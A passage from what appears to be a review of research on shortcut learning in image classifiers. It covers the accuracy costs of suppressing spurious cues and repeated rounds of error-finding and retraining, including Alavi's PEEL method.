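This is a correlation, measured with one network design and perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm. Yeats and colleagues also relied mainly on ordinary classifiers to check that the altered images showed the new class. They did not test natural errors or generated errors such as NatADiff's, which can differ much more from any training photograph.

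### Accuracy on ordinary images

A classifier that gives up a helpful cue loses the most accuracy when the object is hard to recognise without it. In a version of Alavi's cat and dog test with four cues, an ordinary network scored 99.2% on images like those in its training set. The animals' own features were enough for an accuracy of only about 73%.

Suppressing a cue by discarding images can lower accuracy and make a classifier more vulnerable to another cue. Li and colleagues balanced UrbanCars this way. Balancing both the background and object cues left about 80 of the 8,000 images, and accuracy on the usual mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Balancing only the background left about 800 images, and accuracy fell to 92.6%, but the accuracy drop caused by misleading objects grew from about 11 points to 36.

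In the adversarial training experiments, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 93.1% after training without perturbations, 84.9% after training with ε at 0.5, and 58.4% after training with ε at 2.

These losses do not always occur. Fine-tuning on the failures found with AdaVision left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 88.4%. However, average accuracy can stay the same while a classifier makes new errors, if it corrects as many old ones. Training on SafeFix's images of red hair, a colour on which CLIP had not done badly, improved overall accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy on real photographs of red hair.

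### Repeated rounds of finding errors and retraining

If fixing one shortcut exposes another, the search for errors can be repeated. The few experiments that repeat some part of this process have mixed results. Updating the error set frequently made Just Train Twice perform worse, and Yeo and colleagues found no benefit in depth estimation from generating difficult images over several rounds instead of all at once.

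Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for a second shortcut after removing the first, which neither experiment did. It proposes edits, measures how much each one changes the classifier's scores, discards edits that alter the object, retrains on the rest, and then repeats the search on the retrained classifier. On the watermarked birds, PEEL identified both cues in the first round and found nothing new in the second. In one run, a version that takes its proposals from the classifier's own mistakes missed the watermark in the first round but found it in the second, after the classifier had been retrained on images with varied backgrounds.

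A search for cues can end too early if it checks only whether predictions change. When eight cues all indicate the same class, changing one rarely changes the prediction because the other seven outweigh it. Such a test found no cues in three of five runs, whereas PEEL's test, which measures changes in the score, found all eight.

Later rounds can also raise false alarms. When Alavi retested edits for cues that training had already dealt with, the original test wrongly flagged 9 of 28. After seeing this problem, Alavi compared each edit with an irrelevant edit of the same kind, such as replacing one water background with another, and the false alarms disappeared.

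The successful repairs used exact edits, which were possible because the researchers had assembled the images from separate parts. Alavi ran only one round with edits made by a generative model, and worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds was 78.9% instead of 98.0%. The main weakness was that only 14–43% of the edits that passed the automatic check had actually changed the background to the other type, although the edits rarely damaged the object.
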